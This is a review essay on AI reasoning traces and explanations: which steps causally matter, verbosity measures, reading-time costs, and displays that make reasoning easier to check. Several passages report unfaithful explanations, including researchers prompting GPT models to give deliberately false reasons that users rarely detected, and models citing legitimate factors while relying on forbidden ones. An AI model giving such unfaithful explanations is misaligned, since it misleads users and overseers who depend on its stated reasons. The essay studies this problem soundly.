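|---|---|
| A | Notes that James is doing sprints |
| B | Restates the number of sprints and the distance |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | Proposes to understand the components first |

The right answer is C. When the researchers deleted C, the model no longer stated the distance at that point and instead began, "So first, maybe I should find". B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the distance, but deleting B did not change the target, probably because the question itself still gave the distance.

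The test therefore measures influence on what the model writes next, which is different from supplying information. It also doesn't show that the final answer would change. Both models solved all 15 problems, and a model that takes the steps in another order would probably still reach 540 metres.

Removing text from a trace while the model is still working could change the rest of the solution, because text that looks unnecessary to a reader may affect what the model writes next. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens in a trace carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that their meaning in English is a poor guide to this role. Removing the same text from the display after the model has finished can't affect the answer.

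But some filler is not useful. *Think Clearly* (2025) uses the model's attention scores to find redundant text and removes that text to improve the reasoning. These scores indicate how much the model draws on each earlier token. Developers who want shorter traces should therefore test how a cut affects the model instead of judging by how the text reads.

### Influences that deleting one sentence misses

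A test that deletes one sentence at a time from a reasoning trace can miss information that matters if the trace repeats it. If a trace about a ferry states twice that check-in closes at 5:45, deleting either sentence changes nothing because the other remains, but deleting both might change the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes this problem. After researchers removed or replaced an important step, models could still recover the correct answer from other steps.

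The problem affects some of Levy and colleagues' own questions. In one, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence that gives the ratio. Levy and colleagues scored this as wrong, but the trace repeats the ratio just before the calculation, so those participants had correctly identified information the calculation uses. The score of 29% therefore probably understates how well people follow the argument.

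Redundancy doesn't explain everything, though. The correct choice in that question was the sentence stating that Seattle has 20 sheep, and that number also appears elsewhere in the trace.

One solution is to delete sentences in groups. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looks for the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's answer, which accounts for steps that can replace each other or only work together. The paper treats the result as evidence about the model's behaviour, not as a record of its computation.

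Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid deletion altogether. They stop a trace before a given step and have the model finish it 50 times, then do the same after that step. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer:

importance = P(original answer, after the step) − P(original answer, before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

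The researchers then tested whether other models could find the important steps from the text. Even the best judge without special training scored far below the maximum that measurement noise would allow. Training helped judges much more on traces that ended in a wrong answer than on traces that ended in a right one. The judges were models, not people, and the traces came from a small Qwen model. Still, the results, obtained without deleting anything from the traces, support Levy and colleagues' broader conclusion that the wording of a step is a poor guide to its effect.

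Resampling also can't identify the steps that an argument logically requires if the model would reach its answer from any point in the trace, because every step then scores zero.

The method can also show when a whole trace has little effect on the answer, as when a hint has already determined it. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model's answer matched the hint 95% of the time.

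### When a sound argument is enough

A reader may not need to know how the model reached its answer. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. If the model memorised the answer, 120, a faithful explanation would not teach the student how to work it out. An explanation that multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 is more useful, even if the model didn't reach its answer that way.

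When readers can check each step of the displayed reasoning, the argument supports the answer regardless of what happened inside the model. This is a good objection to treating faithfulness as the main test of that reasoning. Levy and colleagues' participants were poor at identifying causal links, but they may have been capable of checking the arithmetic.

The objection is weaker when the answer is a judgment that readers can't verify from the argument alone. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The explanation might list legitimate factors while the model relies on something the law forbids, and the judge couldn't discover this by checking that the listed factors are true. Faithfulness also matters to anyone who wants to predict how the model will treat the next case, as the example of GPT-5.2's moral principle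 shows.

### Whether users notice unfaithful explanations

An early experiment found that people could recognise deliberately false explanations only when they had something to compare them with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), Sharma, Siu and colleagues asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested headlines in 11 response styles. Some styles included an explanation, and in two of these the researchers had told the model to make the explanation false.

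When participants ranked the responses by trustworthiness, they placed false explanations below ordinary ones but above responses in which the assistant only claimed to have thought carefully. When they rated each response separately, the style made no detectable difference to trust (*p* = 0.60), and most agreed that they trusted the assistant. Most chatbots show one response at a time, so the separate ratings are probably closer to normal use.

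The experiment is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems. The researchers assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful without testing this. A model told to give a false reason may also give a strange one, so participants could have ranked those responses lower because they were less plausible.

Later studies give little reason to think users can do better. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading explanations that barely improved their predictions. Levy and colleagues' participants mostly failed to find the sentence that mattered, even with a hint. Neither study asked people to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

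*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures which concepts in a question affect a model's answer and compares them with the concepts its explanation mentions. Researchers could now use this method to test directly whether people trust unfaithful explanations, which don't match the model's behaviour, as much as faithful ones. They would select explanations of both kinds, have people rate them for plausibility, and keep pairs with similar ratings. If people trusted both kinds equally, the reason could not be that the unfaithful ones seemed more plausible.

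## Measuring unnecessary text and its cost to the reader

An explanation takes time to read, whether or not it is faithful. To judge whether it is worth that time, developers need to know how much of the text is unnecessary and how much the rest helps the reader make decisions. Length-controlled win rates adjust ratings for length, but they don't measure how much of an answer is unnecessary.

### Counting excess characters

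One approach is to write the shortest adequate answer by hand and count what a model adds to it. Borisov and colleagues did this for YapBench, a test they released in January 2026. It has 304 prompts, made up of 60 unclear messages such as "help", 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a one-line command. If *L* is the length of the model's answer in characters and *B* is the length of the shortest adequate one, then

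excess = max(0, *L* − *B*)

The shortest answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The longer answer "George Orwell wrote 1984, a novel published in 1949." has 52, so its excess is 39 characters.

A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three categories. Suppose a model's excesses on three factual questions are 0, 39 and 310 characters, so its median is 39. If its medians are 90 for unclear messages and 21 for commands, its score is (90 + 39 + 21) ÷ 3 = 50. The median stops one rambling answer from dominating the score, but it also hides how long that answer was. The score would still be 50 if the excess of 310 characters were 3,000.

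The researchers tested 76 models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. These six show the range:

| Median excess characters | Overall | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (lowest) | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
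| GLM-4.5 (highest) | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

The highest score is about 63 times the lowest. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically added about four words and GLM-4.5 about 240, assuming roughly six characters per word, including the space. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

The test counts only the visible answer, and a model that reasons first doesn't necessarily write a longer one. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2's score rose from 87 to 90, DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 426 to 215, and Qwen-Plus's rose from 267 to 800.

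YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, because the researchers considered the questions too easy for models to get wrong. If a model answered only "Sahara" when asked for the world's largest desert, the answer would be wrong but have no excess. Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Antarctica and explained that low precipitation defines a desert. YapBench counts that explanation as excess, but a reader who expected the Sahara might need it to believe the answer.

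Extra text can also do harm that a character count doesn't measure. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added the false claim that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger.

### Verbosity as a sign of uncertainty

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions with reference answers of one to three words and told the models to answer as concisely as possible. They define "verbosity compensation" as text that a model could compress without losing information. In practice, they counted any response of more than three tokens as an instance of it.

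The researchers sorted the verbose responses that were not fully correct into five types: vague answers, repetition of the question, lists of several possible answers, extra detail and extra formatting. On average, GPT-4o gave verbose responses 29% of the time, and Llama 3 70B had the lowest rate, at 14%. The 50.4% reported for GPT-4 in the paper's abstract is GPT-4o's rate on a single set of questions, about books and film scripts.

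Verbose responses were also less accurate. Their average recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, was 12 percentage points lower, even though a longer response has more chances to include those words. The models also showed more uncertainty when they wrote more, which the researchers compared to human hesitation. But the short and long responses were to different questions, so harder questions may have caused both the extra words and the mistakes.

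A three-token limit leaves no room for useful detail. When a user asked who ran the fastest 40-yard dash in the NFL, one model replied "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds". The name didn't match the reference answer. Even if it had, the response would have counted as verbose for including the time, which someone asking about a record may well want.

For step-by-step reasoning, the researchers counted a response as verbose if any step had more than ten tokens. By that rule, this one-line solution to the ticket problem is verbose unless the model splits it into shorter steps: "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 17 tickets cost $408."

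### Finding the shortest path through a trace

A reasoning trace has no handwritten minimum to compare it with. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, look for one inside the trace itself:

1. Split the trace into steps, using GPT-5 to merge fragments and to separate steps that do two things.
2. Have GPT-5 label each step by its role, such as inference, checking, correction or repetition.
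3. Find the steps that state an answer, and test which of those answers are right.
4. Link the steps into a graph. Each step normally leads to the next, but shortcuts bypass confirming checks and rejected attempts.
5. List the paths from the start to a right answer. Beginning with the shortest, ask GPT-5 whether the answer follows from those steps alone, and keep the first path that passes.

The redundancy ratio is the share of steps that are not on this path:

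redundancy = (all steps − steps on the path) ÷ all steps

Here is the method applied to the earlier problem of a meeting that starts at 9:40 and lasts 85 minutes (the wording is invented):

| Step | Text | On the path? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 plus 85 is 1025, so 10:25. | No |
| 2 | That can't be right, because an hour has 60 minutes. | No |
| 3 | An hour after 9:40 is 10:40. | Yes |
| 4 | Another 25 minutes makes 11:05. | Yes |
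| 5 | Check: 85 minutes before 11:05 is 9:40. | No |

Step 2 rejects step 1, so a shortcut leads from the start to step 3. Step 5 comes after the answer, so only steps 3 and 4 are on the path. The other three of the five steps are redundant, so the redundancy is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%.

Li and colleagues measured redundancy in 21 models on 896 questions about mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. Average redundancy ranged from 33% for Gemini 3 Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max, with gpt-oss-120b at 34% and DeepSeek R1 at 78%.

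The ranking may partly reflect how much of its model's reasoning each company reveals. According to the paper, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 used similar numbers of tokens (about 4,200 and 4,300), but Gemini's reasoning had 11 steps and R1's had 150. That is nearly 390 tokens a step for Gemini and 29 for R1. Most likely, the token count covers Gemini's full hidden reasoning, while the steps come from a summary. A summary omits most of the detours in the original reasoning, so its low redundancy shows little about how redundant the original was.

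To test the method, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the shortest paths without the final answer, then gave the rewritten paths to the models that had produced the traces. The models kept about 95% of their original accuracy. This suggests the path contains enough for a model to reach the answer, though a person may need more.

The method treats a check as unnecessary if it confirms the answer. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculates that 91 minutes pass between 3:52 and 5:23, then converts both times to minutes since midnight and gets 91 again. The second calculation gives a reader useful evidence that the answer is correct.

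Each measure would therefore count some useful text as waste:

| Measure | What it treats as necessary | Useful text it would count as waste |
|---|---|---|
| YapBench | A handwritten minimal answer | The reason a surprising answer is right |
| Verbosity compensation | At most three tokens | A date, a unit or a second relevant fact |
| CoTJudger | The shortest path to a right answer | A check by a different method |

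In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak describe the underlying problem as a trade-off between an explanation's length and its ability to justify the correct answer. Each of the three measures uses a preset standard for how much is sufficient. None tests whether people who read only the shorter text understand or check the answer as well as those who read everything.

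### What the model needs and what the reader needs

Text that a reader could skip may still have helped the model reach the answer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, a paper from June 2026, tested whether extra length in itself improves a model's accuracy. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times and paired a shorter solution with one at least 1.5 times as long. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model and followed the same plan, according to a model judge. The researchers then calculated

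difference = accuracy of longer solutions − accuracy of shorter solutions

| Results on a set of competition mathematics problems | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) |
| Models trained on DeepSeek R1's output and released by DeepSeek | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) |

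Writing out the same plan at greater length made almost no difference for most reasoning models. On easier school mathematics, it helped some models without reasoning training, by as much as 8 points for a small Mistral model.

The result also helps explain why longer traces are more often wrong. One Qwen model's longer traces tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), but the correlation almost disappeared when Wang and Reid compared solutions with the same plan. Models probably write more because an attempt is going badly, rather than failing because they write more.

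The researchers also had a model label the extra text in the longer solutions, without being told which solution in each pair was right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer solution was right than when it was wrong. Checking was more common when the longer solution was right, both in DeepSeek's models and in the independently trained ones. CoTJudger would leave many of those checks off the shortest path, so a developer who trained a model to lower its redundancy ratio might remove some of the text that helps the model most.

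In a second experiment, Wang and Reid gave models concise and wordy rewrites of the same reasoning, with the numbers hidden, and had them finish the problem. The wordy versions usually helped, typically by 1 to 4 points. In a related test, padding a concise version with fluent but irrelevant text gave almost none of this benefit.

No human read any of these solutions. A restatement that doesn't help the model can still help a reader, and a check that helps the model might be too technical for a reader to follow.

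### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answer are weighing effort against the benefit of being right. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. Solving the problem alone or checking the AI's explanation takes more work. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if checking it is much easier than solving the problem and a right answer is worth the effort.

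The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route, either as a highlighted line through the maze or as a written list of moves ("left, left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

| Change | Overreliance | Estimated reduction (95% interval) |
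|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted route, easy maze | No clear change | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Adding a highlighted route, medium maze | No clear change | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Adding a highlighted route, hard maze | Fell | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted instead of written route, medium maze | Fell | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted instead of written route, hard maze | Fell | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
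| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | Fell | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The estimates are coefficients from statistical models, not percentage points, so they show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size. The researchers expected the highlighted route to help in medium mazes, but it didn't clearly do so.

Written routes were no better than the AI's suggestion alone, even though they contained the same moves as the highlighted line. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but the group was very small.

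The last study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. People chose between a maze that paid 100 credits and came with only the AI's suggestion, and one that paid less but also came with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment towards the point where people would find the two equally attractive. People gave up about 19 credits (just under 2 cents) more for highlighted routes than for written ones. They also gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones.

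The mazes were a favourable case for explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible sign of the error. A language model's reasoning can omit a step or include an invented fact without any visible sign.

### How the account fits later results

A long trace resembles the written list of moves more than the highlighted line, so the cost-benefit account predicts that it will do little to reduce overreliance. Many people will find it easier to accept the answer than to check the text. This fits the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in which explanations did not reduce acceptance of wrong answers and people rarely opened the sources.

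If the account is right, explanations should also help most with problems people find hard. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they could not solve a problem judged the answer more accurately with a trace than without one. The effect of the maze bonus also supports the earlier suggestion that paying Cohen and colleagues' students for correct answers helped them benefit from explanations.

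The effort of checking a trace can't by itself explain all the results. If a trace takes too much effort to check, people can ignore it, so they should do no worse than people who see only the answer. But people who saw the full trace in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment solved fewer problems. The different model and the hidden answer might explain this.

Kim and colleagues' participants usually accepted wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself. This conflicts with the blue line, which suggests that people will reject an answer once its error is obvious.

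A shorter explanation is not always easier to check. Participants in Friedman and colleagues' study caught more errors in medium-length text than in short text, although that result is only suggestive. Cutting a step saves reading time, but the reader may then have to work it out.

### Calculating the net value of extra text

Extra text is worth showing if the mistakes it prevents cost more than the mistakes it causes plus the time it takes to read. As in the formula for false trust, *p* is the share of answers that are right, and *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the reader accepts. A subscript 0 means without the extra text and 1 means with it. Then

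net value per answer = (1 − *p*) × (*b*₀ − *b*₁) × *H* − *p* × (*a*₀ − *a*₁) × *K* − *T*

Here *H* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, *K* is the loss from rejecting a right one, and *T* is the loss from time spent reading.

Suppose a passage adds 300 words to an answer. At 240 words a minute, it takes 1.25 minutes to read, which costs about $0.63 if the reader's time is worth $30 an hour. Suppose also that 20% of answers are wrong, and that the passage reduces acceptance of wrong answers by 5 percentage points without affecting acceptance of right ones. It then prevents 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 mistakes per answer, so it is worth reading only if a mistake costs more than $0.625 ÷ 0.01 = $62.50.

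The break-even point changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Wrong answers | Fall in acceptance of wrong answers | Extra words | Break-even cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 300 | $62.50 |
| 20% | 5 points | 60 | $12.50 |
| 5% | 5 points | 300 | $250.00 |
| 20% | 1 point | 300 | $312.50 |

The same text therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless the remaining mistakes are more serious. Three hundred words would be too many for a restaurant recommendation but could easily be worth reading for a drug dose.

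Errors that the text causes can matter just as much. Suppose the text in the first row also makes readers reject 1 percentage point more of the right answers, and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so this adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 mistakes per answer, which cancels most of the benefit and raises the break-even cost from $62.50 to $312.50.

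Text can also be worth reading even if it increases overreliance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations increased agreement with wrong answers, but people made about 3.2 fewer mistakes per hundred questions overall. If an explanation added 120 words, reading it would cost $0.25 of the reader's time, so it would be worth reading if a mistake cost more than about $7.80.

These calculations assume that people read all the text. Someone who skips it loses almost no time but gains nothing from it. The formula also leaves out other benefits, such as learning how to solve the next problem.

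A reader's time usually costs far more than generating the text. Three hundred words are roughly 400 tokens, which cost 0.4 cents at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. The reader's time in the example costs about 150 times as much. Borisov and colleagues calculate what developers pay for a model's excess tokens. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues found that 12 models often wrote much more than necessary, and focus on the energy the models use.

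### How much an explanation could help

Before testing an explanation on people, researchers can estimate how much room it has to improve their decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define three quantities for this:

- The theoretical value is the gap between a perfect user of all the available information and someone who knows only how common each outcome is.
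- The human-complementary value is the part of the available information that people's unaided decisions don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is how much people's decisions actually improve when they see the explanation, which researchers measure by showing it to a random half of them.

Suppose people have to spot fake hotel reviews and half the reviews are fake. Someone who gives the same verdict every time scores 50%. If a perfect reader could score 80%, the theoretical value is the difference, 30 points. If people score 60% without an explanation, they have 20 points left to gain. If they score 68% with one, its behavioural value is 8 points, or two-fifths of those 20 points.

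Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for a perfect decision-maker who already has the case and the AI's prediction. The system computes the explanation from those two things, so the explanation can't contain anything new about the right answer. Explanations can therefore help only when people don't fully use the information they already have. That shortfall may be especially large for chatbot users, who often lack the background knowledge to use that information.

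The researchers reanalysed two earlier experiments with older AI systems. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction improved their accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words improved it by 7 points (3 to 10), so better decisions don't prove that an explanation's content helped. The highlighting may have worked just by making people read more carefully.

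In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations' effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Most explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgments captured, so the researchers could have predicted the disappointing result from a pilot study without explanations.

Guo and colleagues use this approach to dispute a claim by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations improve decisions only when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A note that the AI is unreliable may lead people to rely more on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't help them verify any particular answer. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues show that easy verification can help, but they don't rule out other ways that explanations could help.

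The behavioural value measures only decision quality. To find out whether an explanation is worth showing, researchers would still have to weigh that value against the time and effort it takes to read the explanation.

### Reading time in medical practice

Some of the best field measurements of reading time come from hospitals' tests of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The drafts don't explain a model's reasoning, but as with such explanations, it matters whether the text saves more time than it takes to read.

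*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) examined 10,679 replies by 122 physicians over three periods. One group got AI-generated drafts early, one got them later, and one never got them.

| Median reading time per message | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access (25 physicians) | 26 s | 31 s | 31 s |
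| Later access (27 physicians) | 25 s | 29 s | 32 s |
| No access (70 physicians) | 21 s | 22 s | 23 s |

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* reports that access to drafts in the study significantly increased reading time and made replies longer, but did not change the time physicians spent replying. The drafts may not account for the whole increase in reading time. If the later group had no drafts until the third period, as its name suggests, its median reading time had already risen by 4 seconds before it received them.

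A second study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, compared replies that clinicians started from scratch with replies that kept at least 10% of the AI's draft:

| Median time | Started from scratch | Used the draft |
|---|---|---|
| From opening the message to acting on it | 34 s | 53 s |
| Writing the reply | 88 s | 74 s |
| Total | 157 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who used the draft took 19 seconds longer before they started writing, then spent 14 seconds less writing. Total time did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.69). When they started from a draft but discarded most of it, they spent 100 seconds writing, and the median total was 171 seconds. The clinicians chose when to use the drafts, so the messages may have differed. For example, a clinician might start from scratch when the reply is obvious, which would make the drafts look slower than they are.

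These times also show why word counts are only a rough guide to cost. At 240 words a minute, a clinician could read about 76 words in 19 seconds, but clinicians may have skimmed a longer draft or spent part of that time deciding what to do with it. At $120 an hour, 19 seconds costs about $0.63, the same as reading 300 words in the earlier example.

A survey that asks users only whether an AI's text saves them time could produce misleading results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages and did not consistently save time, yet many clinicians felt that their workload was lighter. Working from existing text may be less tiring than starting with a blank page, which would be a benefit that measuring time alone does not capture.

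## Displays that make reasoning easier to check

If readers skip checking because it takes too much effort, developers could try to reduce that effort by changing how a product displays the reasoning or by training the model to write reasoning that is easier to check.

### What readers need to verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters little whether the explanation describes how the AI reached that answer.

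Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check with the right display, such as the mazes with highlighted routes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. Similarly, a passage from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm lets a reader check an AI's answer about his birthplace. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive is less useful, because it shows what influenced the AI but not whether the review is positive overall.

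The information a display needs depends on the question. A route drawn through a maze proves that there is a way out, but not that the route is the shortest of three. Fok and Weld expect people to need all three routes to check that. Someone who asks which of three trains is cheapest can't verify the answer from one fare, however clearly the display presents it. The reader also needs enough knowledge to recognise a correct step, so a derivation that a physicist can check in a minute doesn't help someone who doesn't know the symbols.

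If people could verify answers perfectly, they would accept every right one and solve the remaining problems themselves. With *q* as the AI's accuracy and *h* as the person's, the two together would score

joint accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *h*

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time, so even a poor AI helps slightly. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the problems the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than other problems.

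Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. The person and the AI together outperformed either one alone in all five tasks where explanations let people verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did so without explanations, when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

Fok and Weld found this pattern by classifying the explanations themselves, using studies whose results were already known. The tasks also differed in other respects, and many of the 24 involved predictions that nobody can verify in advance, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Guo and colleagues' objection that explanations can also help in other ways still applies.

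### Finding planted errors with interactive displays

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better display makes the same reasoning easier to check. They analysed results from 125 students at two American universities, each of whom used one of four displays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the displays from solutions to school mathematics problems.

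One maths problem is to find the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The plain-text display gives the problem, the steps and the answer. The interactive text display shows one step at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back. The interactive program turns each step into a line of simple code, such as "width = 10 × 6 ÷ 12". The interactive graph draws each value as a node, with lines showing which values produced it. All three interactive displays also keep the problem and a summary of its key numbers in a panel beside the reasoning, and give each variable its own colour.

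Each student judged whether ten explanations of four to seven steps were correct and identified the faulty step in any they thought was wrong. Nine of the ten had a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit or a missing step.

| | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive program | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the explanation correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
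| Found the faulty step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per explanation | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

Students did better with every interactive display than with plain text, both at judging the explanation (*p* from 0.003 to 0.047) and at finding the faulty step (*p* from <0.001 to 0.045).

The first row is weaker evidence than students' success at finding the faulty step. A student who called all ten explanations wrong would have scored 90%, which is higher than any group's average, so a display could have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. A random guess at the faulty step would succeed only 14% to 25% of the time. The study shows little about how often students wrongly reject sound explanations, since each student saw only one.

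The time saving is uncertain. The paper's abstract says interactive displays led to faster responses, but no display's response times differed reliably from those for plain text. The largest gap was about 7 seconds, while the standard deviation within each group was around 40 seconds. The paper also reports the same test statistic for judging explanations, finding the faulty step and response time, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors.

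No display made a statistically significant difference for any single kind of error. Each student saw each kind only once, which left about 30 judgments per display for each kind of error. The study therefore can't show whether these displays help people spot missing steps, the error that readers of moral verdicts noticed least often.

### Structure or interaction

In Zhou and colleagues' study, students' success at finding the faulty step was 13 percentage points higher with the interactive text display than with plain text. Much of what the study calls interactive is structure. The side panel, summary and colours would work just as well on paper, and only the buttons require the reader to do anything. No group had only the structure or only the buttons, so any of the display's features could have caused the improvement.

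Students' ratings suggest the buttons may not have been essential. Only 57% of those who used the program rated step-by-step presentation neutrally or positively, compared with 82% for interactive text and 97% for the graph. Yet students found the faulty step about as often with the program as with interactive text. This evidence is weak because the program may have helped in other ways.

The summary and panel probably make invented or miscopied numbers easier to catch because they put the question beside the reasoning. The plan layout in Lim and colleagues' study may have made such errors harder to catch by giving readers more text to match up.

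The students were most satisfied with the graph, found the program most engaging, and most wanted to study mathematics with interactive text. They could have solved these school problems themselves, so the results may not apply to readers who struggle to follow the steps.

### Turning a long trace into a map

The solutions in that study were short, but real traces can be hundreds of steps long, which makes it hard for readers to know where to look. *ReTrace* addresses this by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide a DeepSeek R1 trace into phases, from defining the problem to stating the final answer, and summarise each one.

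Readers can explore the result in two views. One fills the screen with a block for each phase. Clicking a block reveals smaller blocks, and clicking those reveals the original text. The other is a timeline in which phases with more steps have longer bars.

The maps can show when reasoning is indirect. When R1 was asked how many years passed between a truce that expired in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422, 88% of the steps in its trace were checking and refinement. One participant commented that the model had already solved all three of the study's problems by the end of the second phase.

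Each of the 18 participants used the raw trace and both views, with a different problem each time. Scores and ratings in this table are medians:

| | Raw trace | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | | | |
| Quality of participant's summary of the strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Error in estimating the share spent on checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
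| **Reported by participants** | | | |
| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Preferred display | 1 | 11 | 6 |

The evidence for better comprehension is modest. The largest measured difference is in participants' estimates of how much of the trace was checking, but both views displayed that share. Participants wrote somewhat better summaries with the maps, although the paper does not report this difference as significant. The timeline gave the worst results for finding where the model became confident.

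The evidence that people liked the maps is much stronger. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the maps, and the blocks significantly reduced reported workload. But participants did not finish significantly faster or judge the answers more accurately.

These maps also depend on a second model to group and summarise the steps. A reader who trusts a phase's summary may never open the text that contains an error. The study can't show how often this happens, because its questions were too easy to test error detection.

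### Letting readers edit the reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, Hippo, that lets users change a model's reasoning before the model uses it to write an answer. Hippo turns a DeepSeek R1 trace into a tree of topics that appears one node at a time, and users can add, edit, delete or regenerate nodes. If someone wants to know where to go for spring break and the trace includes a question about their budget, Hippo can pause so that they can answer it.

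An editable tree could let users add information the AI lacks, which easier checking can't do. In Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, for example, participants could have added each candidate's personality score.

Sixteen people compared Hippo with a plain-text trace that they could also edit, using two personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of your hospitality. They rated each system from 1 to 7:

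| | Editable text | Hippo | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Made sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confident about own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

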